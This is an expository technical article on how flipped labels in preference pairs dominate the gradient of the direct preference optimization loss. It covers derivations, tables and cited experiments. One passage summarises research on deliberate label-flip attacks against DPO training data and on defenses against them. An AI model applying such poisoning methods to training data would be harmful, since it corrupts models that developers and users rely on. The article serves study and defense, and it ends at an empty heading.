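# Why mislabeled pairs dominate the gradient of the direct preference optimization loss

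## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and flipped labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, each labeled to show which response is better. The more strongly the model contradicts a pair's label, the more weight that pair gets in the gradient. This is useful when the model is wrong and the label is right, but it also means that a pair whose label was recorded backwards can get close to the maximum weight.

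Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to people's comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO skips both steps and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, call it a standard objective for training on a fixed set of preferences. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use it to transfer a large model's coding and mathematics skills to models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

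### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it and a label. By convention, y_w (for "winner") is the response labeled as better, and y_l is the other one. Labels come from human annotators, language models acting as judges, reward models, or sometimes a program that can check the answers. A label records which response was judged better, but not by how much.

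DPO therefore needs an assumption about how labels relate to quality, and it takes one from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

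The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves it unchanged, a property DPO requires.

### Reference policy, implicit reward and margin

In this literature, a policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. DPO keeps the RLHF objective, which favors policies that earn high rewards while staying close to a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The positive constant β controls how strongly the objective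 penalizes that difference.

This problem has a known solution. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high rewards:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the first term. For a policy π_θ in training, β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of the response y, and the margin of a pair is the difference between two implicit rewards:

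m = β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of y_w by 5 and lowered that of y_l by 15. The margin is then 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2. The margin measures only movement away from the reference, so the policy may still give y_l the higher probability if the reference favored it by a wide enough gap. For the same reason, every margin is zero when training starts from the reference policy, whether the labels are correct or wrong. A model "disagrees" with a label when the margin is negative, which means the policy has moved towards y_l relative to y_w.

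Margins from training runs with different values of β are not directly comparable, because β multiplies the whole margin. With β at 0.5, the movement in the example would produce a margin of 10. Both 0.1 and 0.5 are realistic values. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried both in *ROPO* and found that 0.1 worked better for dialogue and 0.5 for summarization.

### The DPO loss as logistic regression

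Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives p = σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The DPO loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Training minimizes its average over the dataset.

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It computes a score, passes it through σ to get a probability, and picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most likely. Here the outcome is which response the annotator chose, and the score is a difference of rewards. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) show the parallel in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They label the two responses A and B in arbitrary order, let d be the margin of A over B, and set Y to +1 if the annotator chose A and −1 otherwise. The loss becomes −log σ(Yd), the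 usual logistic loss.

Textbook logistic regression computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas DPO uses a neural network. Cai and colleagues remove this difference in their analysis by approximating the network near its starting point. Each response gets a fixed list of features, the policy gets one adjustable coefficient per feature, and the margin reduces to β times a weighted sum of the feature differences between the two responses. In that approximation, DPO is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. Statisticians studied how wrong labels affect logistic regression long before DPO, and Luo and colleagues cite work on misclassified outcomes from as early as 1988.

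Reversing a label swaps y_w and y_l, which turns m into −m and changes nothing else about the pair. The table shows the effect on the loss.

| Margin under the correct label | Probability of the correct label | Loss, correct label | Loss, reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.002 |

In each row the reversed label costs exactly m more than the correct one, because log(1 + e^m) = m + log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss on a wrong label thus has no ceiling: it keeps growing as the model becomes more confident of the right answer. (How hard the pair pulls on the parameters is a separate matter, which depends on the slope of the loss rather than its height.)

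### Flipped pairs and random flips

In a flipped pair, the recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. Suppose a prompt asks for code that returns the largest number in a list xs, and the two responses are max(xs) and min(xs), a contrast Cai and colleagues use as an illustration. If the dataset records min(xs) as the winner, the pair is flipped, and every training step on it pushes the model towards returning the smallest number. A model with a margin of 3 in favor of max(xs) would have a margin of −3 under the flipped label.

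Such a mistake is unlikely in the data that Cai and colleagues train on, because they run the code, keep only winners that pass verification, and require every loser to fail at least one test. Most preference data has no such safeguard. People misread a response or click the wrong button, and AI judges also make mistakes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The count fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem itself and then graded the pair with its own answer as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the example shows how a competent judge can still produce flipped labels.

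The usual mathematical model of such mistakes is the random flip. Each label is reversed with probability ε, the flip rate, independently of the prompt, the responses and the other labels. If an annotator would choose y₁ with probability P, the dataset records y₁ as the winner with probability

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

With P at 90% and a flip rate of 20%, this comes to 74%. Flips move every probability towards one half, and at ε = 1/2 the labels carry no information, so theoretical work assumes a smaller rate. In some classification problems, errors can be more common in one direction than the other. Liang and colleagues point out that this distinction does not apply to preference pairs, because swapping the two responses swaps the two directions.

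Researchers differ on which preference labels count as incorrect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a careful annotator facing a reward lead of 1 picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) count these choices as noise because they define a noisy preference as any that goes against the true reward. Luo and colleagues treat them as ordinary chance variation and use "flip" only for an additional reversal of the label. The same dataset can therefore have a different flip rate under each definition. The two definitions nearly coincide for pairs with a large reward gap, which are the pairs where a well-trained model can assign a very low probability to a wrong label.

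Real labeling mistakes are not uniformly random, and are probably more common when the two responses are close in quality. Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summarization and dialogue, using three kinds of simulated error: random flips, choices that become less reliable as the rewards get closer, and choices based on a slightly wrong reward. At equal noise rates, the models performed about equally well. This is decent evidence that random flips can stand in for real mistakes, though the test used only one small model and treated another model's scores as the truth.

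The random-flip model fits ties less well because neither label is correct, so a tied pair cannot be flipped in the strict sense. In the formula above, a tie has P = 1/2, and swapping its label does not change the probabilities. Luo and colleagues list ties as a separate problem that arises when an annotation interface forces a choice between responses of equal quality, and Cho and colleagues put them in a separate category from clean and flipped pairs.

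### How noisy real preference data is

Papers on this subject often say that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy. The range seems to originate with Gao and colleagues, who compiled it in a table from earlier publications. Liang and colleagues repeat it with seven citations, but these add no independent support, because they are Gao and colleagues' paper and the six publications used for its table.

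That table's only entry for human labelers, 19 to 37%, comes from Zheng and colleagues, who had people compare chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in MT-bench. Two people agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them, and subtracting these from 100 gives the 19 and the 37. The figures therefore measure how often two people differ, without reference to any ground truth. The 37% figure also counts cases where one person saw a tie and the other had a preference, which are not reversals. The labelers were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues considered experts, though Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers.

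The other entries are for AI judges (15 to about 41 percent) and reward models (21 to 37 percent), and they apply only to datasets that such systems labeled. At least some of them are also disagreement rates, because the 15 to 34 percent for AI judges on MT-bench matches how often GPT-4 and the human labelers disagreed.

The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which labels are flipped. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that two annotators each independently get it wrong with probability ε. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so a disagreement rate of 19% corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%. Under these assumptions, the usual range overstates the error in individual labels. But independence is an optimistic assumption. Annotators who share a bias toward long or confident answers will agree on the same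 wrong label, and counting disagreements will not reveal those errors.

Other measurements are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Under the independence assumption, that implies a flip rate of roughly 17% per expert. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts or daily life. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites earlier reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, is inconsistent.

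Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable annotators are, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% raw agreement among the human judges on MT-bench, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. Alpha corrects for chance, so 0 means the agreement expected from chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

People are not even consistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same response in 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance. The sample is tiny, but these inconsistencies, unlike disagreements between annotators, can't be due to differences in taste between people.

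Some of the measured noise between annotators is real disagreement rather than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. When they sorted a sample by cause, mistakes in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Differences over length were the most common cause in both. For example, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

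This kind of check requires a dataset that has several annotators per pair and keeps each person's label, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that such datasets are scarce. Once the necklace pair has been reduced to a single label, DPO handles it the same way as the pair that marks min(xs) as better than max(xs). If the model leans toward the response labeled worse, the margin is negative and the loss is high.

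## How much each pair contributes to the gradient

How much a pair changes the model depends on its gradient, the list of derivatives of its loss with respect to the model's parameters θ. At each step, the optimizer averages the gradients of a batch of pairs and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

### Deriving the gradient

A pair's loss ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) depends on the parameters only through the margin m, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

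∇ℓ = ℓ′(m) · ∇m.

The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which gives the first factor:

ℓ′(m) = −σ′(m)/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

For the second factor, recall that m is β times a difference of log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy does not change during training, so its terms have zero gradient and drop out:

∇m = βv, where v = ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x).

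Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair:

∇ℓ = −β σ(−m) v.

The vector v points in the direction that raises the log-probability of y_w relative to y_l fastest. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so every pair moves the parameters along its own v. The number σ(−m) is the gradient weight w(m). It lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the pair pulls. (Readers who check this against the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* will find the two responses swapped inside the sigmoid there. That version would give the most weight to pairs the model already gets right. The formula in the paper's main text has the correct sign.)

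| Margin m | Probability of the recorded label, σ(m) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Every pair starts with a margin of zero and therefore a weight of one half. As the margins move away from zero, the weights change very unevenly. Lowering a margin from −4 to −8 raises the weight by less than 2%, because the weight is already close to its upper limit of 1, while raising a margin from 4 to 8 divides the weight by more than 50.

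### The weight as a residual

Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), the weight equals 1 − p. Statisticians call this a residual, meaning the outcome that occurred, counted as 1, minus the probability the model assigned to it. The gradient of any logistic regression has this form. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the coefficient on each pair is Yσ(−Yd), where the label Y sets the sign and the sigmoid sets the size.

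When the labels are correct, this weighting is sensible. A pair that the model ranks wrongly with a margin of −2 counts more than seven times as much as a pair it ranks correctly with a margin of 2. A pair's contribution shrinks as the model learns it, so nobody has to decide when to remove it. The residual also gives training a natural stopping point. If the model treats a group of pairs alike, their residuals cancel exactly when p equals the fraction of the group's labels that agree with the model.

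*Direct Preference Optimization* presents the weighting as a strength of the method. An annotation under the gradient formula reads "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and the paper supports this with an experiment on unlikelihood training. This simpler baseline raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, without weighting pairs by their margin. On summarization prompts it produced gibberish, including a summary that was mostly the word "when".

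This experiment is good evidence that the weight has to shrink as the margin becomes large and positive. With a constant weight, the objective is linear in the margin, so a model can always improve its score by driving the probability of y_l closer to zero. The paper attributes the gibberish to unconstrained minimization of this kind. The experiment does not show that the weight has to stay near 1 when the margin is very negative, which is where flipped pairs end up once the model has learned the right answer.

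Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO makes its strongest updates on pairs where the policy favors y_w less than the reference policy does. They consider this helpful when the data is plentiful and well labeled, but they expect mislabeled pairs to be among these pairs too. Liang and colleagues call the weighting aggressive and say it can amplify the effect of wrong labels. They think it may suit clean datasets, but that such datasets are rare.

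A very negative margin can mean that either the model or the label is wrong, and which is more likely depends on how good the model already is. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, 10% of labels are flipped at random, and the model's probabilities for the correct answer are accurate. A pair with a margin of −4 then has an 86% chance of being mislabeled, so DPO gives nearly its maximum weight to a pair whose label is probably wrong. When an untrained model disagrees with a label, that is much weaker evidence that the label is wrong, and the same weight would usually correct a real mistake by the model.

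### What a flipped label changes

Recall that reversing a label adds m to the loss:

−log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m.

Taking the gradient of both sides shows what the reversal does to training. With v still defined by the correct order of the responses,

∇ℓ(flipped) = ∇ℓ(correct) + βv.

Flipping a label changes the gradient by βv regardless of the current margin. This is consistent with the table of weights, because the weights under the correct and flipped labels always sum to 1. If the model is confident and right, with m = 4 under the correct label, the correct label pulls it toward the right answer with weight 0.018, and the flipped label pulls it away with weight 0.982. If the model is confident and wrong, with m = −4 under the correct label, the correct label has weight 0.982 and the flipped label has weight 0.018.

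So flipping a label changes the gradient by the same multiple of v, however strongly the model's ranking conflicts with the label. If the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, nearly all of that change is a push in the wrong direction, whereas if it ranks the pair backwards, the change is mostly the loss of the correction that the right label would have provided.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) states this identity and uses it to design defenses against deliberate label flips. The paper works mainly with log-linear policies, in which the features of each response are fixed. This keeps v constant, so flipping a given pair adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training. The identity also holds for any differentiable policy, including a full language model, but there v changes as the parameters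 move. Because a flip only changes the sign of v, a defender can calculate the size of each possible flip's effect without knowing which labels an attacker has flipped.

The identity also shows what random flips do on average. If each label is reversed with probability ε, a pair's expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

The flips therefore act like a penalty of ε on every unit of margin. *PORT* (2026), a method that reweights individual tokens to counter noisy labels, defines gradient bias as the deviation of the noisy gradient from the noise-free one. For DPO with random flips, the expected bias is ε times the average of βv. The benefit of a larger margin under the correct labels, σ(−m), shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, while the penalty stays at ε, so the two are equal at some margin.

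### The pooled model

The pooled model simplifies the dataset so that the weights can be added up. All clean pairs have the same margin M, all flipped pairs have the margin −M, and every pair has the same v apart from its sign. Averaged over the dataset, clean pairs push M up with a weight of (1 − ε)σ(−M), and flipped pairs push it down with a weight of εσ(M). With 10% of labels flipped, the totals are as follows.

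| M | Clean pairs' weight | Flipped pairs' weight | Flipped pairs' share | Net push on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 10% | +0.400 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.073 | 23% | +0.169 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.088 | 45% | +0.019 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 69% | −0.053 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.098 | 86% | −0.082 |

At M = 4, the flipped pairs are only a tenth of all pairs but carry about 86% of the total weight, mainly because the clean pairs' weights shrink. Between M = 0 and M = 4, the clean pairs' weight falls by a factor of about 28, while the flipped pairs' total weight roughly doubles. That total can never exceed 0.1, because no single weight can exceed 1.

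The two groups balance when (1 − ε)σ(−M) = εσ(M). Since σ(M)/σ(−M) = e^M, this happens at

M = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is about 2.2 for a flip rate of 10%. The average loss is also at its minimum here, because its slope is zero and the loss is convex in M. At this point the model gives each correct label a probability of 1 − ε, or 90%, exactly matching the fraction of recorded labels that are correct. The balance point falls as noise increases: it is 4.6 at a flip rate of 1%, 1.4 at 20% and 0.4 at 40%. The flipped pairs' share of the weight at the balance point is always one half, even when they make up only 1% of the data.

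In this model, the flipped pairs dominate the gradient only when the margin is above the balance point, where they hold most of the weight and pull the margin back. Below that point, the clean pairs hold most of the weight and the margin grows. The flipped pairs therefore limit how confident the model becomes, but they can't reverse its preferences as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, because the balance point stays positive. Without any flipped pairs, the margin would keep growing for as long as training continued.

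For the same reason, a pooled model that starts at M = 0 and takes small steps would approach M = 2.2 and never reach 4. The 86% figure describes a model that is already at M = 4. Real datasets contain pairs with very different margins, some well above the balance point, and a large network can also fit individual flipped labels instead of treating all pairs alike. Real training runs therefore need separate study.

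The balance point also applies to pairs where the correct preference is uncertain. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the best margin of y₁ over y₂ is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the noisy data records y₁ as the winner. In the earlier example, where a 20% flip rate turns a 90% preference into 74%, the best margin is about 1.05, less than half of the 2.20 that clean labels would give. Liang and colleagues prove the matching result for probabilities and conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise, because the fitted probability shifts in proportion to the flip rate. The policy still learns the order of the two responses, but it learns a smaller difference between them than it should.

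### How β changes the weights

The constant β appears twice in the gradient, as a factor in front and inside the margin. To separate the two, let Δ be the log-ratio gap, which is the margin divided by β. It measures how far the policy has moved toward y_w relative to y_l, in units that do not depend on β. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ).

The β in front scales the gradients of all pairs equally, so it doesn't change the flipped pairs' share of the total. At the start of training the slope is exactly −β/2, so the first gradient should be proportional to β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, confirmed this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 dataset. Over a twentyfold range of β, the size of the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%. With plain gradient descent, lowering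 β has the same effect on the first step as lowering the learning rate. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW rescale their steps, which partly hides this effect.

The β inside the sigmoid determines how far apart the weights are for a given movement of the policy. At β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a margin of 4 requires a log-ratio gap of 40, which means the odds of y_w over y_l have grown by a factor of e⁴⁰, more than 10¹⁷, relative to the reference policy. Small changes per token can produce this gap because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the gap reaches 40 when each token of y_w becomes about 10% more likely and each token of y_l about 10% less likely. At β = 0.5, which the same paper used for summarization, a margin of 4 requires a gap of only 8.

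The next table instead holds the policy's movement constant. All correct preferences have a log-ratio gap of 10, and 10% of the labels are flipped.

| β | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share | Gap at which the groups balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 11% | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 23% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 94% | 4.4 |

With a very small β, all pairs keep a weight near one half, and flipped pairs contribute little more than their share of the data. With β at 0.5, the same policy is far past the balance point, and flipped pairs account for almost all the weight. A small β still does not fix wrong labels, because the balance point is at the same margin for every β. A smaller value only lets the policy move further from the reference before the flipped pairs stop it.

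Lowering β does not always move the policy further from the reference. In Kruzhilov's runs, which all used the same learning rate, the divergence from the reference policy at the end of training rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002. At still smaller values, the gradients were so weak that the policy stayed close to where it started. To explain this, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops having any practical effect once its slope falls below a fixed tolerance. Each pair's slope starts at β/2, so if β/2 is below the tolerance, the pairs have no practical effect from the start. On this assumption, the policy moves furthest when β is about 4.6 times the tolerance.

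*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uneven effect of β in the related loss from *SimPO* (2024), which drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Raising β increases the gradients of pairs the model ranks wrongly and reduces those of pairs it already separates well. In the paper's example, a pair with a reward gap of 0.5 before scaling by β still has an active gradient at β = 5, but the gradient is close to zero at β = 10. The formula gives slopes of 0.38 and 0.07. For a gap of −0.5, the slope rises from 4.6 to 9.9. In DPO, a small increase in β strengthens a pair's gradient if its margin is below about 1.28 and weakens it otherwise.

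Fan and colleagues consider wrongly ranked pairs the most troublesome part of a dataset because they can severely disrupt training. They also use the effect to explain an earlier finding that the best β depends on the data. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered win rates from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small quality gap but raised them from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large one. A larger β concentrates training on strong disagreements between the model and the labels, which helps when those disagreements are mostly the model's errors.

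### The gradient difference also varies

A pair's contribution to the gradient depends on ‖v‖, the length of v, as well as on its scalar weight. The pair's full gradient has length β · σ(−m) · ‖v‖, and ‖v‖ can vary a great deal between pairs. A clean pair with a weight of 0.018 has as long a gradient as a flipped pair with a weight of 0.982 if its v is about 55 times as long.

The size of a pair's gradient depends partly on response length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so v is the sum of the token gradients for y_w minus the sum for y_l, as *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) shows. DPO does not divide by the number of tokens, and the appendix of *SimPO* warns that long responses can dominate training as a result. v grows faster with length when the token gradients point the same way. If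 100 token gradients have equal norm, their sum has 100 times that norm when they are aligned, but only about 10 times when they are unrelated. Length also affects the scalar weight, because the margin is a sum over tokens too.

A pair tends to contribute less to the gradient when its two responses are similar. If both begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly. In a pair that contrasts max(xs) with min(xs), only the differing token and the tokens after it contribute to v. A pair that contrasts a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer has hundreds of tokens that can contribute. If a labeling error reversed both pairs and the model disagreed equally with both labels, the pair with the long answer would probably move the parameters more.

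More generally, the squared length of v is the sum of the squared lengths of the two responses' gradients, minus twice their inner product, which measures how far they point the same way. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that these quantities also determine how each response's probability changes. A DPO step on a pair raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. That condition can fail when one response is much longer than the other. The step still widens the margin, but the two probabilities may both rise or both fall. The scalar weight controls how strongly a pair affects its margin, but does not determine which response's probability moves.

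Houliston and colleagues argue that a pair's contribution also depends on how probable its responses are. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so they conclude that DPO makes stronger updates on responses that are already unlikely. This is partly right. Unlikely tokens do contribute more, but only up to a limit, and the division makes the effect look larger than it is. A network computes a score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. With respect to those scores, the gradient of a token's log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the token, and its length never exceeds √2, however unlikely the token is.

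An experiment by Yang and colleagues indicates how much the length of v can matter. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of ranked Reddit comments, with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on the original labels. The divergence was 0.041 when they chose the reversed pairs at random, and 0.155, almost four times as much, when they chose the pairs with the longest v. Under the features the experiment used, 35,256 of the pairs had a v of zero, so reversing their labels had no effect.

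The direction of v matters as well as its length. In a third version, Yang and colleagues chose flips whose vectors combined to push training toward a particular target policy. Only 42% of these flips were among the 30% of pairs with the longest v, yet the divergence rose to 0.289. These policies used frozen features and had only 384 adjustable coefficients, so the exact ratios may not hold for a full language model.

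## When flipped pairs come to dominate during training

A flipped pair gets a large gradient weight only when its margin is well below zero, and no pair starts there. Training goes through roughly three stages. At first, the correctly labeled majority determines the direction of the updates. Then the margins of the flipped pairs fall and their weights rise. If training continues long enough, the model memorizes the flipped labels, and the weights of those pairs fall again.

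### The first steps

Every pair starts with a weight of one half, so flipping a label at the start of training reverses the pair's gradient without changing its length. If labels are flipped at random at a rate ε, the expected first gradient is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the gradient from correct labels. It points in the right direction but has 60% of the full length at a flip rate of 20%, and 20% of it at a flip rate of 40%. The flips also add random error to each batch, which averages out over many pairs.

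Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for a family of losses that includes DPO. They study early training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. In their setup, prompts fall into two clusters with opposite correct answers, and each label flips with probability ε. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly, and the error bound does not depend on ε until ε gets close to one half. The required gap between ε and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs, so it is about eight times smaller with 100,000 pairs than with 1,000. This supports the claim that the majority sets the direction. However, the setup uses single-token responses, and the error measure depends only on the sign of each margin, so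 the theorem does not cover how confident the model becomes.

The flips must also be random for the argument to hold. If they follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern as early as it learns the correct preferences. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. Random flips at a 10% rate lowered its accuracy on test pairs from 63.3% to 62.3%. Flips that favored shorter responses, at the same rate, lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

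### How the margin of a flipped pair falls

With a learning rate η, one gradient step on pair i moves the parameters by ηβσ(−mᵢ)vᵢ. For a small step, this changes the margin of another pair j by about

Δmⱼ = ηβ² σ(−mᵢ) (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The inner product vᵢ · vⱼ is positive when training on the two recorded labels changes the model in similar ways, as when both labels rank working code above broken code. Reversing one label makes the product negative, so each step on the clean pair lowers the flipped pair's margin. Each step on the flipped pair raises that margin by ηβ²σ(−mⱼ)‖vⱼ‖², but the pair gets only one such step per epoch (one pass through the data), while steps on thousands of similar clean pairs may lower the margin.

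During training, a flipped pair's weight rises from one half towards 1, while the weights of the clean pairs shrink. In the pooled model, this continues until the total weights of the two groups are equal. With a flip rate of 10%, that happens at a margin of 2.2.

If a flipped pair resembles no other pair, nothing pushes its margin down, so the model learns the wrong label from the start and the pair's weight never exceeds one half. The flipped pairs that gain the most weight are those whose correct label the model can infer from other pairs.

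### Memorization

The pooled model stops at the balance point because it treats all pairs alike, whereas a large network can also adjust to a single pair while barely affecting the others. To include this, suppose that each pair's v has a second, private component, at right angles to the shared direction and to the private components of all other pairs. Every pair pushes on the shared direction, but only one pair pushes on each private direction. The shared part of the margin therefore settles quickly, and the private parts grow slowly. With 10% of labels flipped, training passes through these points:

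| Point in training | Clean margin | Flipped margin | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Shared direction in balance | 2.2 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Flipped labels half learned | 2.8 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Flipped labels memorized | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 50% |

A flipped pair's weight peaks at the second point, at nine times that of a clean pair, then falls as the model memorizes the flipped label. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight stays at about half, because the shared direction is in balance only while the two groups pull on it equally. But the average weight over all pairs drops from 0.18 to 0.02.

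Researchers first described this order of learning in image classifiers. In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize the noise. Many methods for cleaning image datasets therefore stop partway through training and treat the examples with the highest loss as probably mislabeled.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000, a model answered nearly all the mislabeled items correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. It started to reproduce the wrong answers only later. By the end of training, the models had memorized the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly. Similarly, in the extended pooled model, the shared part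 of the margin, which carries over to new pairs, grows from 2.2 to 3.8 while the model memorizes the flipped labels. Arithmetic has an exact rule, though, and memorization may do more harm where the correct preference is less clear-cut.

There is some evidence that DPO also memorizes individual labels. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) measures how well an attacker can infer the preference labels of training pairs, beyond what the model's prior knowledge and general ability would explain. The attacker had a clear advantage against standard DPO and almost none against the paper's privacy-preserving version. This does not show that the memorized labels include flipped ones, or that memorization happens late in training.

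Some methods for noisy preferences already assume that flipped pairs come to dominate as training proceeds. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a flip probability for each pair, and begin with a warm-up phase because networks learn general patterns before they overfit noisy examples. *PLC-DPO*, by Cho and colleagues, uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training because early margins are too weak to reveal flipped pairs. Removing both the warm-up and a gate that holds back uncertain corrections cut the method's average win rate against DPO from 59% to 49%. But in a test on a larger model, removing only the warm-up made almost no difference (57.9% versus 58.3%), so the gate may have mattered more than the warm-up.

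### The losses of flipped pairs under DPO

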